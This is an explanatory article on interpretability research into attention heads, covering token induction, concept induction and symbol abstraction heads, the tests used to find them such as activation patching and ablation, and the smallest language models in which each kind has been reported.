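# The smallest language models in which concept-level and symbolic attention heads have been reported

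## Attention heads and how their roles are tested

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain small components called attention heads. A head moves information from one place in the text to another. Researchers can state the role of some heads in a sentence. The best-known kind, the token induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and raises the probability of whatever came after it. Other heads appear to work on something more abstract than the literal text. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, and symbol abstraction heads represent an item by its role in a pattern. Researchers have not settled how small a model can be and still contain such heads, partly because the answer depends on the test and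 on which models they happened to try.

### From tokens to logits

A separate program splits text into tokens before it enters a transformer. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and thousands in a large one, and every layer then adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

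Each layer consists of attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to produce one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

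Inside a head, three matrices act on the residual-stream vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and produce a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The head scores the query at the current position against the key at that position and at every earlier one, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head then averages the values with those weights, applies a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

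$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Queries and keys determine where an attention head attends, and values and the output matrix determine what it carries from there. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two operations are separable, so a head can attend to the right word and still carry nothing useful from it.

Models can also pick up a task from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. After seeing three English words with their French translations, many models will translate a fourth, although their parameters (the numbers in their matrices, set during training) have not changed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of measuring this ability. Some researchers count successes on particular tasks after a few examples. The paper instead measures how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones,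 by comparing its error at the 500th token of a text with its error at the 50th. A head can matter a great deal on this measure without mattering for a particular task.

### A token induction head on one sequence

The four tokens "violet lamp seven violet" follow the pattern [A][B] ... [A], where A is "violet" and B is "lamp". An induction head should promote "lamp" as the fifth token. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it. At "lamp", the previous-token head adds to the residual stream the information that the preceding token was "violet".

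At the second "violet", the induction head's query encodes "violet". The key at each position encodes the token before it, so only the key at "lamp" matches. Suppose the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0. Softmax then puts 98% of the attention on "lamp". The value at that position encodes the token itself, and the head's output raises the logit of "lamp".

Induction does not depend on which words are repeated, but on ordinary text a model might also repeat a phrase because it is common in English. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behavior on random tokens. They draw 25 tokens at random, leaving out the most and least common ones, repeat the block four times and put a start marker in front. During the second copy, the token that induction would predict is 24 positions back, just after the earlier occurrence of the current token. The prefix-matching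 score is the average share of attention that a head gives to such positions, over ten sequences. A copying score, from −1 to 1, measures how far the head raises the logit of the token it attends to rather than those of other tokens. An induction head both attends to these positions and raises the logit of the token it attends to. The definition does not specify a mechanism, which is useful because the same paper reports signs that GPT-2 produces this behavior differently, with the earlier head passing along a position and the induction head shifting it by one.

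Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in two-layer models without MLPs. Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 models through training, from purpose-built one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. Every ordinary model with more than one layer formed induction heads. The one-layer models did not, because a head in a one-layer model scores a position using only the current token and the token at that position, with no access to what came before that position. When the researchers changed the keys so that each included some of the previous token's key, one-layer models gained the in-context learning they had lacked.

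Others have since found induction in public models. Tom Lieberum reported probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. In *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, Luick (2024) slightly perturbed one token at a time in a repeated block of 64 random tokens and found a strong response 63 positions later in GPT-2 XL, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. That experiment measured the residual stream as a whole, so its results locate induction in a range of layers but not in specific heads.

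Olsson and colleagues also proposed that some heads in larger models match more loosely than strict induction heads. A strict induction head completes [A][B] ... [A] with [B], while these heads would match an earlier A* that resembles A and predict something similar to what followed it. The examples come from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 on random tokens, also handled prompts that gave a sentence in English, French and German, attending to the earlier word that matched the next one in meaning. Another scored 0.94 and handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the label depends on whether the line pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention from the colons went to earlier lines of the correct category. Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal. They show that one head can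 do both literal and abstract matching, but they don't establish how small a model could have such a head.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect, since one run of the model yields every attention weight. They can rule out a proposed role, because a head that never attends to the expected position cannot copy from there, but they cannot establish one. For example, in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend as induction heads do but lower the logit of the token that induction predicts.

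Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can multiply one head's output by the final matrix to see which tokens it promotes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component's direct effect as the amount it directly adds to the logit of the correct next token. Researchers can also compare a head's outputs across prompts to see whether two different tokens in the same role produce similar vectors. Both methods miss any further processing of the head's output by later layers. The translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

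A component's legible output can also suggest a role that the component doesn't play. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) searched the weights of four models with roughly seven to nine billion parameters for components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They then measured what those components did when the model judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect. Some of the remaining components had no measurable effect, and others pushed against the correct answer.

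Researchers usually test what a component causes by activation patching, which replaces its activation in one run with its activation from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The change in the model's preference between the two answers is the component's causal mediation score. Some researchers divide this score by the difference in preference between the two unpatched runs, so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) does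 this for a model for tabular data.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If the output needs both component A and component B, restoring only one does nothing, but damaging either breaks the answer. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the answer, but damaging only one does nothing. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component plays no part.

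Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it supports no claim about behavior on other prompts. The result also depends on the metric. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting level, and accuracy will not change unless the answer's rank does. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, which captures partial effects. Small models often favor the right answer by only a modest margin, so an accuracy-based test could miss a head that a logit-based test would detect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that, in models of up to six billion parameters, the choice of metric and corruption method can lead to different interpretations.

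Ablation removes a head's contribution by replacing its output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text. Olsson and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time in their small models and concluded that almost all the in-context learning in the versions without MLPs came from induction heads. They ran no ablations on the larger models. A drop in performance does not prove that a head was involved in a function, because removing the head can push later neurons outside their usual range and break functions in which it had no real part.

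An ablation can also break too little, which matters more in the search for weak heads. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct logit whose removal lowers that logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3. They found this self-repair across several model families and sizes, with large variation from one token to the next. It occurs even in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where no head or MLP follows the removed head, because the model's final rescaling step makes up part of the lost effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in a GPT-2 name-copying circuit to two heads that normally work against the correct answer.

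Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does. In their account, the compensating components already oppose the signal before ablation, in proportion to its strength, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. Seven of the ten GPT-2 Small heads that they could test fit this account, but the evidence comes from two narrow tasks, so the general claim remains open. On either view, ablating a head can understate the head's effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backup components recover about 70% of a lost effect, and remark that the remaining 30% is usually still visible. This holds for heads with large effects, but for a head with a weak effect in a small model, the remaining 30% may be indistinguishable from noise.

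### Two meanings of "small", and "smallest reported"

A model can be small in its number of parameters or in the amount of text it was trained on, and the distinction matters for token induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appear abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (1 to 3 billion in the smallest models), in models whose parameter counts differ by a factor of a thousand. On those figures, a 13-billion-parameter model stopped after half a billion tokens would have no induction heads, while a two-layer model trained on ten billion would have them. Lieberum's comment suggested that the context length needed for induction also depends on how useful induction is for the training data, rather than on the model. GPT-2 and a recent model such as Gemma-2-2B differ in parameters, training text and design, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the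 three.

Parameter counts need checking because they can leave out part of a model. The 2022 paper's count of 13 million for the smallest of its larger models excludes the table that turns tokens into vectors. That table has 512 numbers for each of 65,536 tokens, which adds another 34 million parameters.

The smallest model in which anyone has reported a head is only an upper limit on the smallest model that can have one. This limit can be far too high. The smallest model in Luick's experiment, GPT-2 XL, has 48 layers and over a billion parameters, but others had already found induction in models with two layers. A negative result in a smaller model narrows the range only if the test could have detected the head there, and only for the training that the model received. Showing that a size is the smallest possible requires an argument that nothing smaller could work. The one-layer case provides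 such an argument for token induction heads, but the limit is on depth and the design of the keys. A one-layer model of ordinary design would lack the needed information however many parameters it had.

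## Concept induction heads in models of about seven billion parameters

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports concept induction heads in four models with between 6.9 and 8 billion parameters. These heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name at once, whereas token induction heads copy text one token at a time. Copying token by token is enough to repeat a phrase, but it is hard to see how it could produce a translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. For example, the French "pommes de terre" may be split into four tokens and "potatoes" into two.

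The title refers to a theory from the psychology of reading. People can sound out a printed word piece by piece or recognize it whole. Some brain injuries destroy the first ability and largely spare the second. In 1966 two psychologists described a patient who read CANARY aloud as "parrot". Language models make somewhat similar mistakes after researchers remove their token induction heads.

### The concept copying score

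Earlier research had found that models gather the meaning of a multi-token word at the word's last token. A head that copies this meaning elsewhere should carry information about all of the word's tokens, including those after the next one to be predicted. A token induction head carries information about only the next token, and the test for concept induction heads relies on this difference.

The word "waxwing" splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The first line of the clean prompt contains random tokens followed by "waxwing", and the second line repeats the same random tokens followed by only "w". With three random tokens, the lines might be "lamp seven violet waxwing" and "lamp seven violet w". The corrupted prompt has the same second line, but its first line consists entirely of other random tokens, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.

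The researchers patch one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run at the second "violet", the position just before the bird's name. They then measure how much the probability of "ax" rises after the final "w". The head produced the patched output before the model had processed the second "w", so if patching makes "ax" more likely, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word.

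Averaging this rise over a set $C$ of words and names gives the concept copying score of head $h$ in layer $l$:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \left[ P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupt}}(c_2) \right]$$

Here $c_2$ is the second token of the word, $P_{\text{corrupt}}$ is its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{\text{patched}}$ is its probability in the same run with the head's output replaced. Feucht and colleagues used 1,024 names and other subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass".

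The scores are small. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, and the next-strongest head scores about a tenth as much. For example, if patching one head raised the probability of "ax" from 0.10% in the corrupted run to 0.21%, that word would contribute 0.0011 to the average.

The score is a difference in probabilities, so it also depends on the starting probability. If a smaller model gave "ax" a tenth of the starting probability, a head with the same effect on the log-odds would score only about a tenth as high. A near-zero score in a small model would therefore be weak evidence that the head is absent.

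The test also needs a model with enough layers. The patched output is at "violet", but the model predicts "ax" one position later, at "w". The patch can affect that prediction only if a head in a later layer carries the information across, so a head in the last layer always scores zero. A head that finds "waxwing" by matching the preceding words also needs an earlier layer, as token induction heads do, so the test could not detect such a head in a two-layer model. A shallower model might still copy word meanings in some way that the score misses.

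### Telling concept heads from token heads

For comparison, Feucht and colleagues computed a token copying score. They replaced the words with random tokens $r_1 r_2 \ldots$ and measured the effect of each head on the very next token:

$$\text{TokenCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \left[ P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{corrupt}}(r_1) \right]$$

The two scores identify largely different heads. Across all heads, the scores correlate negatively in Llama-2-7b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, and are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Concept heads cluster in the early and middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more common in late layers. The design of the test may account for part of this difference, since only concept heads need later layers to pass on their output.

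A head could also raise the probability of "ax" by copying a list of several tokens, without representing any meaning. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured how much each head raised the probability of the second of several random tokens. Some heads did raise it, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. They call this preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units. The result rules out a head that copies any list equally well, but some list copying could still contribute to the weaker scores.

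Attention patterns provide a separate check. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads attend to "ane", where the meaning of the whole word should be. The last-token matching score measures the concept heads' pattern as a head's average attention to the last token of a name's first appearance, from the position just before its second appearance. The corresponding score for token heads measures attention to the next random token.

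Both scores weight attention by the size of the value vector at each position. This discounts the attention that heads often place on the start marker when they have nothing to copy.

In Llama-2-7b, concept copying scores correlate with last-token matching at $r = 0.44$, and token copying scores correlate with next-token matching at $r = 0.63$. The relationship is significant in all four models but loose. In Llama-2-7b, attention to the last token accounts for about a fifth of the variation in concept copying scores. Some heads also attend to both places. The third-strongest token head in Llama-2-7b attends considerably to the ends of words, and one of the model's concept heads puts up to 20% of its attention on the next token. Searching a small model for concept heads by attention alone would probably pick some wrong heads and miss some right ones.

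### Removing the heads

The scores identify heads that can affect a word's second token in an artificial prompt. To find out whether the models rely on these heads for anything else, Feucht and colleagues ablated them during a vocabulary task. Each prompt gives ten numbered words, then a second list of their counterparts that stops before the tenth. The counterparts might be English translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies. In "nonsense copying", the lists contain random tokens, so the model can only copy them literally.

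The researchers ranked the heads by each score and replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked ones with their averages over 1,024 ordinary documents. Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b lowered its accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but left literal copying intact. Removing token heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms. With either set of heads removed, the model could still copy ordinary English words, presumably because it can copy a familiar word by its meaning or by its tokens.

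Feucht and colleagues repeated the ablations in Llama-2-7b with words of fixed length to test whether the two rankings only separate long words from short ones, since the concept score requires at least two tokens. Removing concept heads still hurt translation more than it hurt literal copying. The gap was clearest for words of two and three tokens and narrower for single-token French words. Concept heads therefore do more than finish long words, although token heads may help to translate short ones.

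In all four models, removing concept heads damaged the tasks that depend on meaning much more than those that depend on form. The models differed in other respects:

| Model | Training tokens | Differences from Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2 trillion | – |
| Llama-3-8b | More than 15 trillion | Capitalization seems to use both kinds of head |
| OLMo-2-7b | 4 trillion | Removing concept heads also hurts nonsense copying |
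| Pythia-6.9b | 0.3 trillion | Removing token heads also hurts translation, synonyms and antonyms |

Ablating token heads has a more striking effect on whole sentences. Feucht and colleagues showed Llama-2-7b a long sentence twice and let it begin a third copy. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased the sentence. It dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times", but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b, which had to copy a short Python loop, wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing. It was the only one of the four models to rewrite the code correctly.

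The number 32 was a compromise, large enough to disrupt exact copying but small enough that the models still copied something. The paraphrases are selected examples, and the results on word lists were less consistent. Llama-3-8b copied a list of English words but left out the numbers, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b reproduced none of the words. In those two models, the concept heads did not make up for the missing token heads on that prompt, even though the words were ordinary English.

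### Word meanings across languages

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should not depend much on the language of the word. Feucht and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-2-7b two translation prompts, each beginning with five worked examples. The first prompt was for translating a Spanish word into Italian, and the second was for translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The researchers inserted the outputs of the top concept heads from the first prompt into the second.

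Feucht and colleagues give the example of "niño", Spanish for "child". With the patched heads, the model answered the Japanese-to-Chinese prompt with the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the answer's meaning but not its language. Patching worked best with about 80 heads, roughly the number at which ablation best separated translation from nonsense copying. Llama-2-7b has 1,024 heads, so about 8% of them seem to carry word meanings.

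This experiment also separates concept heads from function vector heads, whose output carries a summary of the task. The two kinds overlap, and the head with the highest concept copying score in each Llama model is also the top function vector head. Ablation cannot easily distinguish them, because removing either kind lowers translation accuracy, since a model needs both the word and the task. Patching gives different results for the two. When the researchers patched function vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, Llama-2-7b gave the original word in English, so the patch changed the language but kept the meaning. The same patch failed for the Spanish and Japanese prompts, so patching does not separate the two kinds equally well in every set of languages.

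Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for the same information in the weights of Llama-2-7b. They added up the value and output matrices of the top 80 concept heads and applied the resulting matrix to the model's vectors for individual words. They tested the transformed vectors on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, for which the closest word should be Beijing. The transformed vectors gave the correct word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the original vectors. A matrix built from token heads worked better for changes of word form, such as turning "dance" into "dancing".

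Accuracy did not fall when the researchers kept only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions in these matrices. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions alone would not prevent a model of that size from holding a comparable representation, though small models may not learn one.

The patching results across languages come from the two Llama models, and the vector arithmetic results come from Llama-2-7b alone. For OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, the evidence for concept heads consists of the copying scores, the attention patterns and the ablations.

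### Pythia-6.9b and the training checkpoints

Pythia-6.9b is the smallest of the four models, and its results are the hardest to interpret. Removing token heads leaves translation, synonyms and antonyms mostly intact in the other models but damages all three tasks in Pythia-6.9b, although its capitalization and copying of English words remain fairly good. The model's paraphrases are also poor. With 32 token heads removed, it began to repeat the sentence and then switched to a claim about agreeing with the comments. With only 16 removed and a longer opening to continue, it stayed much closer to the original.

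Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation. They suggest that concept and token induction may be partly fused in Pythia-6.9b because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while each of the other models was trained on at least 2 trillion. Size is an unlikely cause, since Llama-2-7b has almost the same number of parameters and shows a clean separation between the two kinds of induction.

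Training length does not fully explain the results either. Among the highest-ranked heads, both Pythia-6.9b and OLMo-2-7b have more overlap between the two kinds than the Llama models do. OLMo-2-7b was trained on twice as many tokens as Llama-2-7b, so it would have less overlap if training length were the only factor. Differences in training text and model design may also contribute.

Saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b allow individual heads to be tracked through training. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads may develop out of token heads. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b. The paper plots scores over training but does not repeat the ablations at each checkpoint. Ablating heads in OLMo-2-7b at about 0.3 trillion tokens would directly test whether short training could explain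 the entanglement of token and concept heads in Pythia-6.9b. That explanation would be plausible if the two kinds of head were still entangled in OLMo-2-7b at that point and separated later.

### Evidence from smaller models

The smallest model Feucht and colleagues tested was Pythia-6.9b. They found concept induction heads in every model, so the lower limit of 6.9 billion parameters comes from their choice of models. The smaller Pythia models would suit a search for these heads at lower sizes, because they were trained on the same text as Pythia-6.9b. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published concept copying scores for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B or the smaller Pythia models.

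However, a later paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Sahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2026), reports concept heads in models with one billion parameters. The researchers wanted to know whether a model needs strong token induction heads before it can learn tasks from examples. They trained models with the Pythia design from scratch on 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one normally and another with a method called HAPAX, which ignores the model's errors on any token it could have predicted by repeating an earlier sequence. This removed about 32% of the tokens from the training signal, and with them most of the training pressure to copy.

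As intended, the HAPAX model was worse at copying, with 66% lower accuracy than the ordinary model at repeating random tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. It still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, including word translation. When the examples never contained the answer, it did better than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks with a significant difference. According to Sahin and colleagues, concept heads and function vector heads "still develop" under HAPAX.

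This lowers the smallest reported size from 6.9 billion parameters to one billion, and the models had been trained on only about a seventh as much text as Pythia-6.9b. But the evidence is weaker than in the 2025 paper. In the summary published with their results, Sahin and colleagues mention concept heads in one sentence, without giving scores or naming the test, and claim a causal role only for the function vector heads. The finding doesn't show how strong the concept heads are at one billion parameters or whether the model relies on them.

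The HAPAX result is also relevant to the OLMo-2-7b checkpoints. If concept heads had to develop out of strong token induction heads, the HAPAX model should have had trouble forming them, because it has so few strong token heads. HAPAX did not fully eliminate token induction, so a weaker link remains possible. The training method also excluded much of what the concept copying score measures. When "waxwing" appears twice in a text, "ax" follows "w" both times, and HAPAX training excludes the model's error on the second "ax". Any concept heads in this model must therefore have formed with little or no direct reward for completing a repeated word.

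*Translation Heads* (2026) uses similar terms for different things. It sorts the heads involved in machine translation into language heads and translation heads, and does not use the concept copying score to test them. Its results for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 hardly depended on how the researchers chose the position in the text at which to test the heads, but the choice mattered more in smaller models. A search that tests only one position, as the concept copying score does, could therefore become less reliable as model size decreases.

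"Concept induction" also has an older meaning in psychology: working out a category from a few of its members. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) study this ability in five models with one to seven billion parameters in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They show each model four members of a category, such as birds or prime numbers, and measure how much more likely other members become. All five models favored words from the right category.

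Success on this task at one billion parameters is not evidence of concept induction heads at that size. Lepori and colleagues used only single-token words, while the concept copying score requires words of at least two tokens. Their models also had to produce new members of a category, whereas a concept induction head copies the meaning of a word already in the text. They attribute the ability to averaging the examples' vectors and then applying a fixed transformation that emphasizes useful features, but they do not say which components of the model do this.

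## How symbol abstraction, symbolic induction and retrieval heads were identified

Concept induction heads depend on what a word means. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that depend only on the role a token plays in a pattern, regardless of which token it is. They report three kinds that work in sequence: symbol abstraction heads, symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. Most of the evidence comes from Llama-3.1 70B, which has about ten times as many parameters as the models in which Feucht and colleagues first reported concept heads. The first version of the paper, from February 2025, covers only a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The extended version of June 2025 adds twelve other models, some of them far smaller.

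### The identity rule task

In the identity rule task, a model completes three-item patterns of random tokens. The patterns follow either the rule ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, or the rule ABB, in which it repeats the second. A prompt contains complete examples of one rule and then the first two items of another example:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The carets separate the items, and the correct answer is "ks". No two examples in a prompt share a token, so nothing about "iac" or "ptest" helps the model choose between "ks" and "ixe". Psychologists used this kind of pattern in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

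A token induction head cannot solve this prompt. At the final caret, it would promote the tokens that followed earlier carets, which are "ilege", "iac", "yi", "ptest" and "ixe", and none of these is the correct answer. A head that copied only from the unfinished line would narrow the choice to two tokens, but it would still need the rule to choose between them. Llama-3.1 70B answers 95% of prompts correctly after two examples, so it must extract the rule somehow.

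### From tokens to roles and back

Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages. In the early layers, a symbol abstraction head at the second "iac" compares that token with earlier items in the same example and attends to the first "iac" because they match. The head's value encodes the matching item's position in the example, whereas an ordinary copying head would carry forward the token "iac". The output means roughly "same as the first item", which is role A. At the second "ptest", the head produces nearly the same output, although the token is different. In an ABB example, the third item matches the second, so the output represents role B.

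The idea comes from the abstractor, a modified transformer whose values are a separate set of learned vectors that do not depend on the input tokens. The abstractor has this separation by design, but Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary language models learn something similar from text.

In the intermediate layers, symbolic induction heads act at the final caret, where the model has to produce the next token. They attend to the third item of each complete example, find role A there, and predict that the next item will also have role A. In the later layers, retrieval heads turn this prediction into a token. The predicted role serves as the query, the roles of "ks" and "ixe" are part of the keys, and the head copies the token whose role matches. (Other papers use "retrieval head" for heads that look up facts in long texts.)

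The last stage works only if the model has already linked "ks" to role A and "ixe" to role B. Yang and colleagues assume it does this by adding a vector for the role to the residual stream at each token's position, as earlier research found for names and their attributes.

Nothing in the unfinished line repeats, so "ks" has role A only because it comes first. A head therefore counts as representing a role if it records "first item" or "second item" within an example, and the task does not require anything more abstract.

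### Prompts that separate roles from tokens

To find out whether a head carries a role or a token, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts. For the example above, without the carets, they are:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Unfinished line | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ABA | ks |
| Changed rule | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ABB | ks |
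| Changed token | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ABA | ixe |

The original and changed-rule prompts have the same answer, and their corresponding examples end in the same tokens, but those tokens play different roles. The researchers patch a head's output from the changed-rule prompt into the original prompt. If the head carries role B, the model should complete the original prompt with its second item, "ixe". Since "ixe" is not the correct answer to either prompt, a head cannot produce this result by carrying over a finished answer.

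The changed-token prompt keeps the rule and swaps the last two tokens. A head that predicts a role outputs A in both prompts, so patching its output from the changed-token prompt into the original should have no effect. A retrieval head selects "ixe" in the changed-token prompt, so patching its output into the original should make "ixe" more likely.

The position of the patch separates the two kinds of head that carry roles:

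| Head type | Source of the patch | Position of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction head | Changed-rule prompt | Third item of each complete example |
| Symbolic induction head | Changed-rule prompt | Last position |
| Retrieval head | Changed-token prompt | Last position |

The test for symbolic induction heads is more ambiguous than the test for symbol abstraction heads. The unfinished lines of the original and changed-rule prompts have their tokens in opposite orders, so a head that merely copies the most recent item also changes its output at the last position. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, point out a similar ambiguity in their version of the task. The models they trained from scratch on that version developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds.

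Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by running each test in both directions, from ABB prompts into ABA prompts and the reverse, and averaging the results. Patching a head that copies the most recent item would favor "ks" in one direction and "ixe" in the other. Since "ixe" is the expected answer both times, the two effects should roughly cancel.

### The causal mediation score

The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model from its original answer toward the expected one:

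$$s = \big(f(c_1^*)[y^*] - f(c_1^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c_1)[y^*] - f(c_1)[y]\big)$$

Here $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of token $y$ after prompt $c$. The original prompt is $c_1$, and $c_1^*$ is the same prompt with the patch applied. The correct answer to the original prompt is $y$ ("ks"), and $y^*$ is the answer expected if the patch works ("ixe").

Suppose the logits of "ks" and "ixe" are 14 and 10 without the patch, and 13.8 and 10.3 with it. The logit of "ixe" minus that of "ks" rises from −4 to −3.5, so the score is 0.5, and the odds of "ixe" against "ks" rise by a factor of about 1.6. In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest symbol abstraction heads score about 0.5, the strongest symbolic induction heads about 1, and the strongest retrieval heads about 1.2.

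Effects of this size seldom change the model's answer. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, notes that Yang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.9 in both prompts. At that probability "ks" leads "ixe" by at least 2.2 logits, so even the strongest retrieval head usually could not reverse the answer alone. The score uses logits, so it can measure these partial effects. It also avoids the concept copying score's dependence on the answer's starting probability.

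The filter limits which models the researchers can test. Wessel applied the same procedure to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B and found that both models rarely reached a probability of 0.9 with fewer than four examples, even when their answers were correct. She therefore kept every pair the model answered correctly. Either filter leaves few usable prompts for a model that mostly fails the task, however many symbol abstraction heads it has.

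Before scoring individual heads, Yang and colleagues patched the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP together, at every layer and position of Llama-3.1 70B. With the changed-rule prompts, the effect appeared first in early layers at the third items and then in intermediate layers at the last position. With the changed-token prompts, it appeared in later layers at the last position. This order matches the proposed order of the stages, and the search was not limited to the positions where the researchers expected an effect.

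### Correcting for 5,120 heads

Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, 64 in each of its 80 layers. Testing each one at the usual 5% level would produce about 256 false positives if none had any effect. Yang and colleagues therefore used a permutation test that accounts for the number of heads.

For each head, every prompt pair yields two logit differences, one with the patch and one without. If the patch does nothing, the two are interchangeable, so the researchers swap them at random, with a 50% chance for each pair, which reverses the sign of that pair's score. They then recompute every head's average over the pairs, up to 200 of them, and record the highest average among all the heads, as Wessel describes. They repeat this 5,000 times to learn how high the best head tends to score by luck. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of those maxima, so the chance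 that even one head passes by luck is below 5%.

All heads in a test share this threshold, which makes weak heads harder to detect in a model that also has strong ones. A random swap changes the sign of a score but not its size, so heads with large scores still produce large averages in the shuffled data. If one head scored 1 on all 200 pairs, its shuffled average would exceed about 0.12 in 5% of the rounds. A second head that scored 0.1 on every pair would then fail the test, despite its consistent effect.

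In Llama-3.1 70B, relatively few heads passed the tests. Symbol abstraction heads were mostly in the early layers, symbolic induction heads in the intermediate layers and retrieval heads in the later layers. Scores for the three types were only weakly correlated across heads, so the tests identify largely separate sets of heads.

### What the heads attend to and represent

A high causal score shows that a head's output at some position affects the choice of rule or token, but not how the head produces that output. Attention patterns provide a partly independent check, since they were not used to choose the heads. Yang and colleagues averaged the patterns of the significant heads over 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule, giving more weight to heads with higher scores.

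All three predictions largely held. Symbol abstraction heads attended from the third item of each example to the first item under ABA and to the second item under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final caret to the third items of the complete examples. Retrieval heads attended from the final caret to the first item of the unfinished line under ABA and to the second item under ABB. For the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, the pattern was stronger in the second example than the first, so the number of examples may affect how easy these heads are to find.

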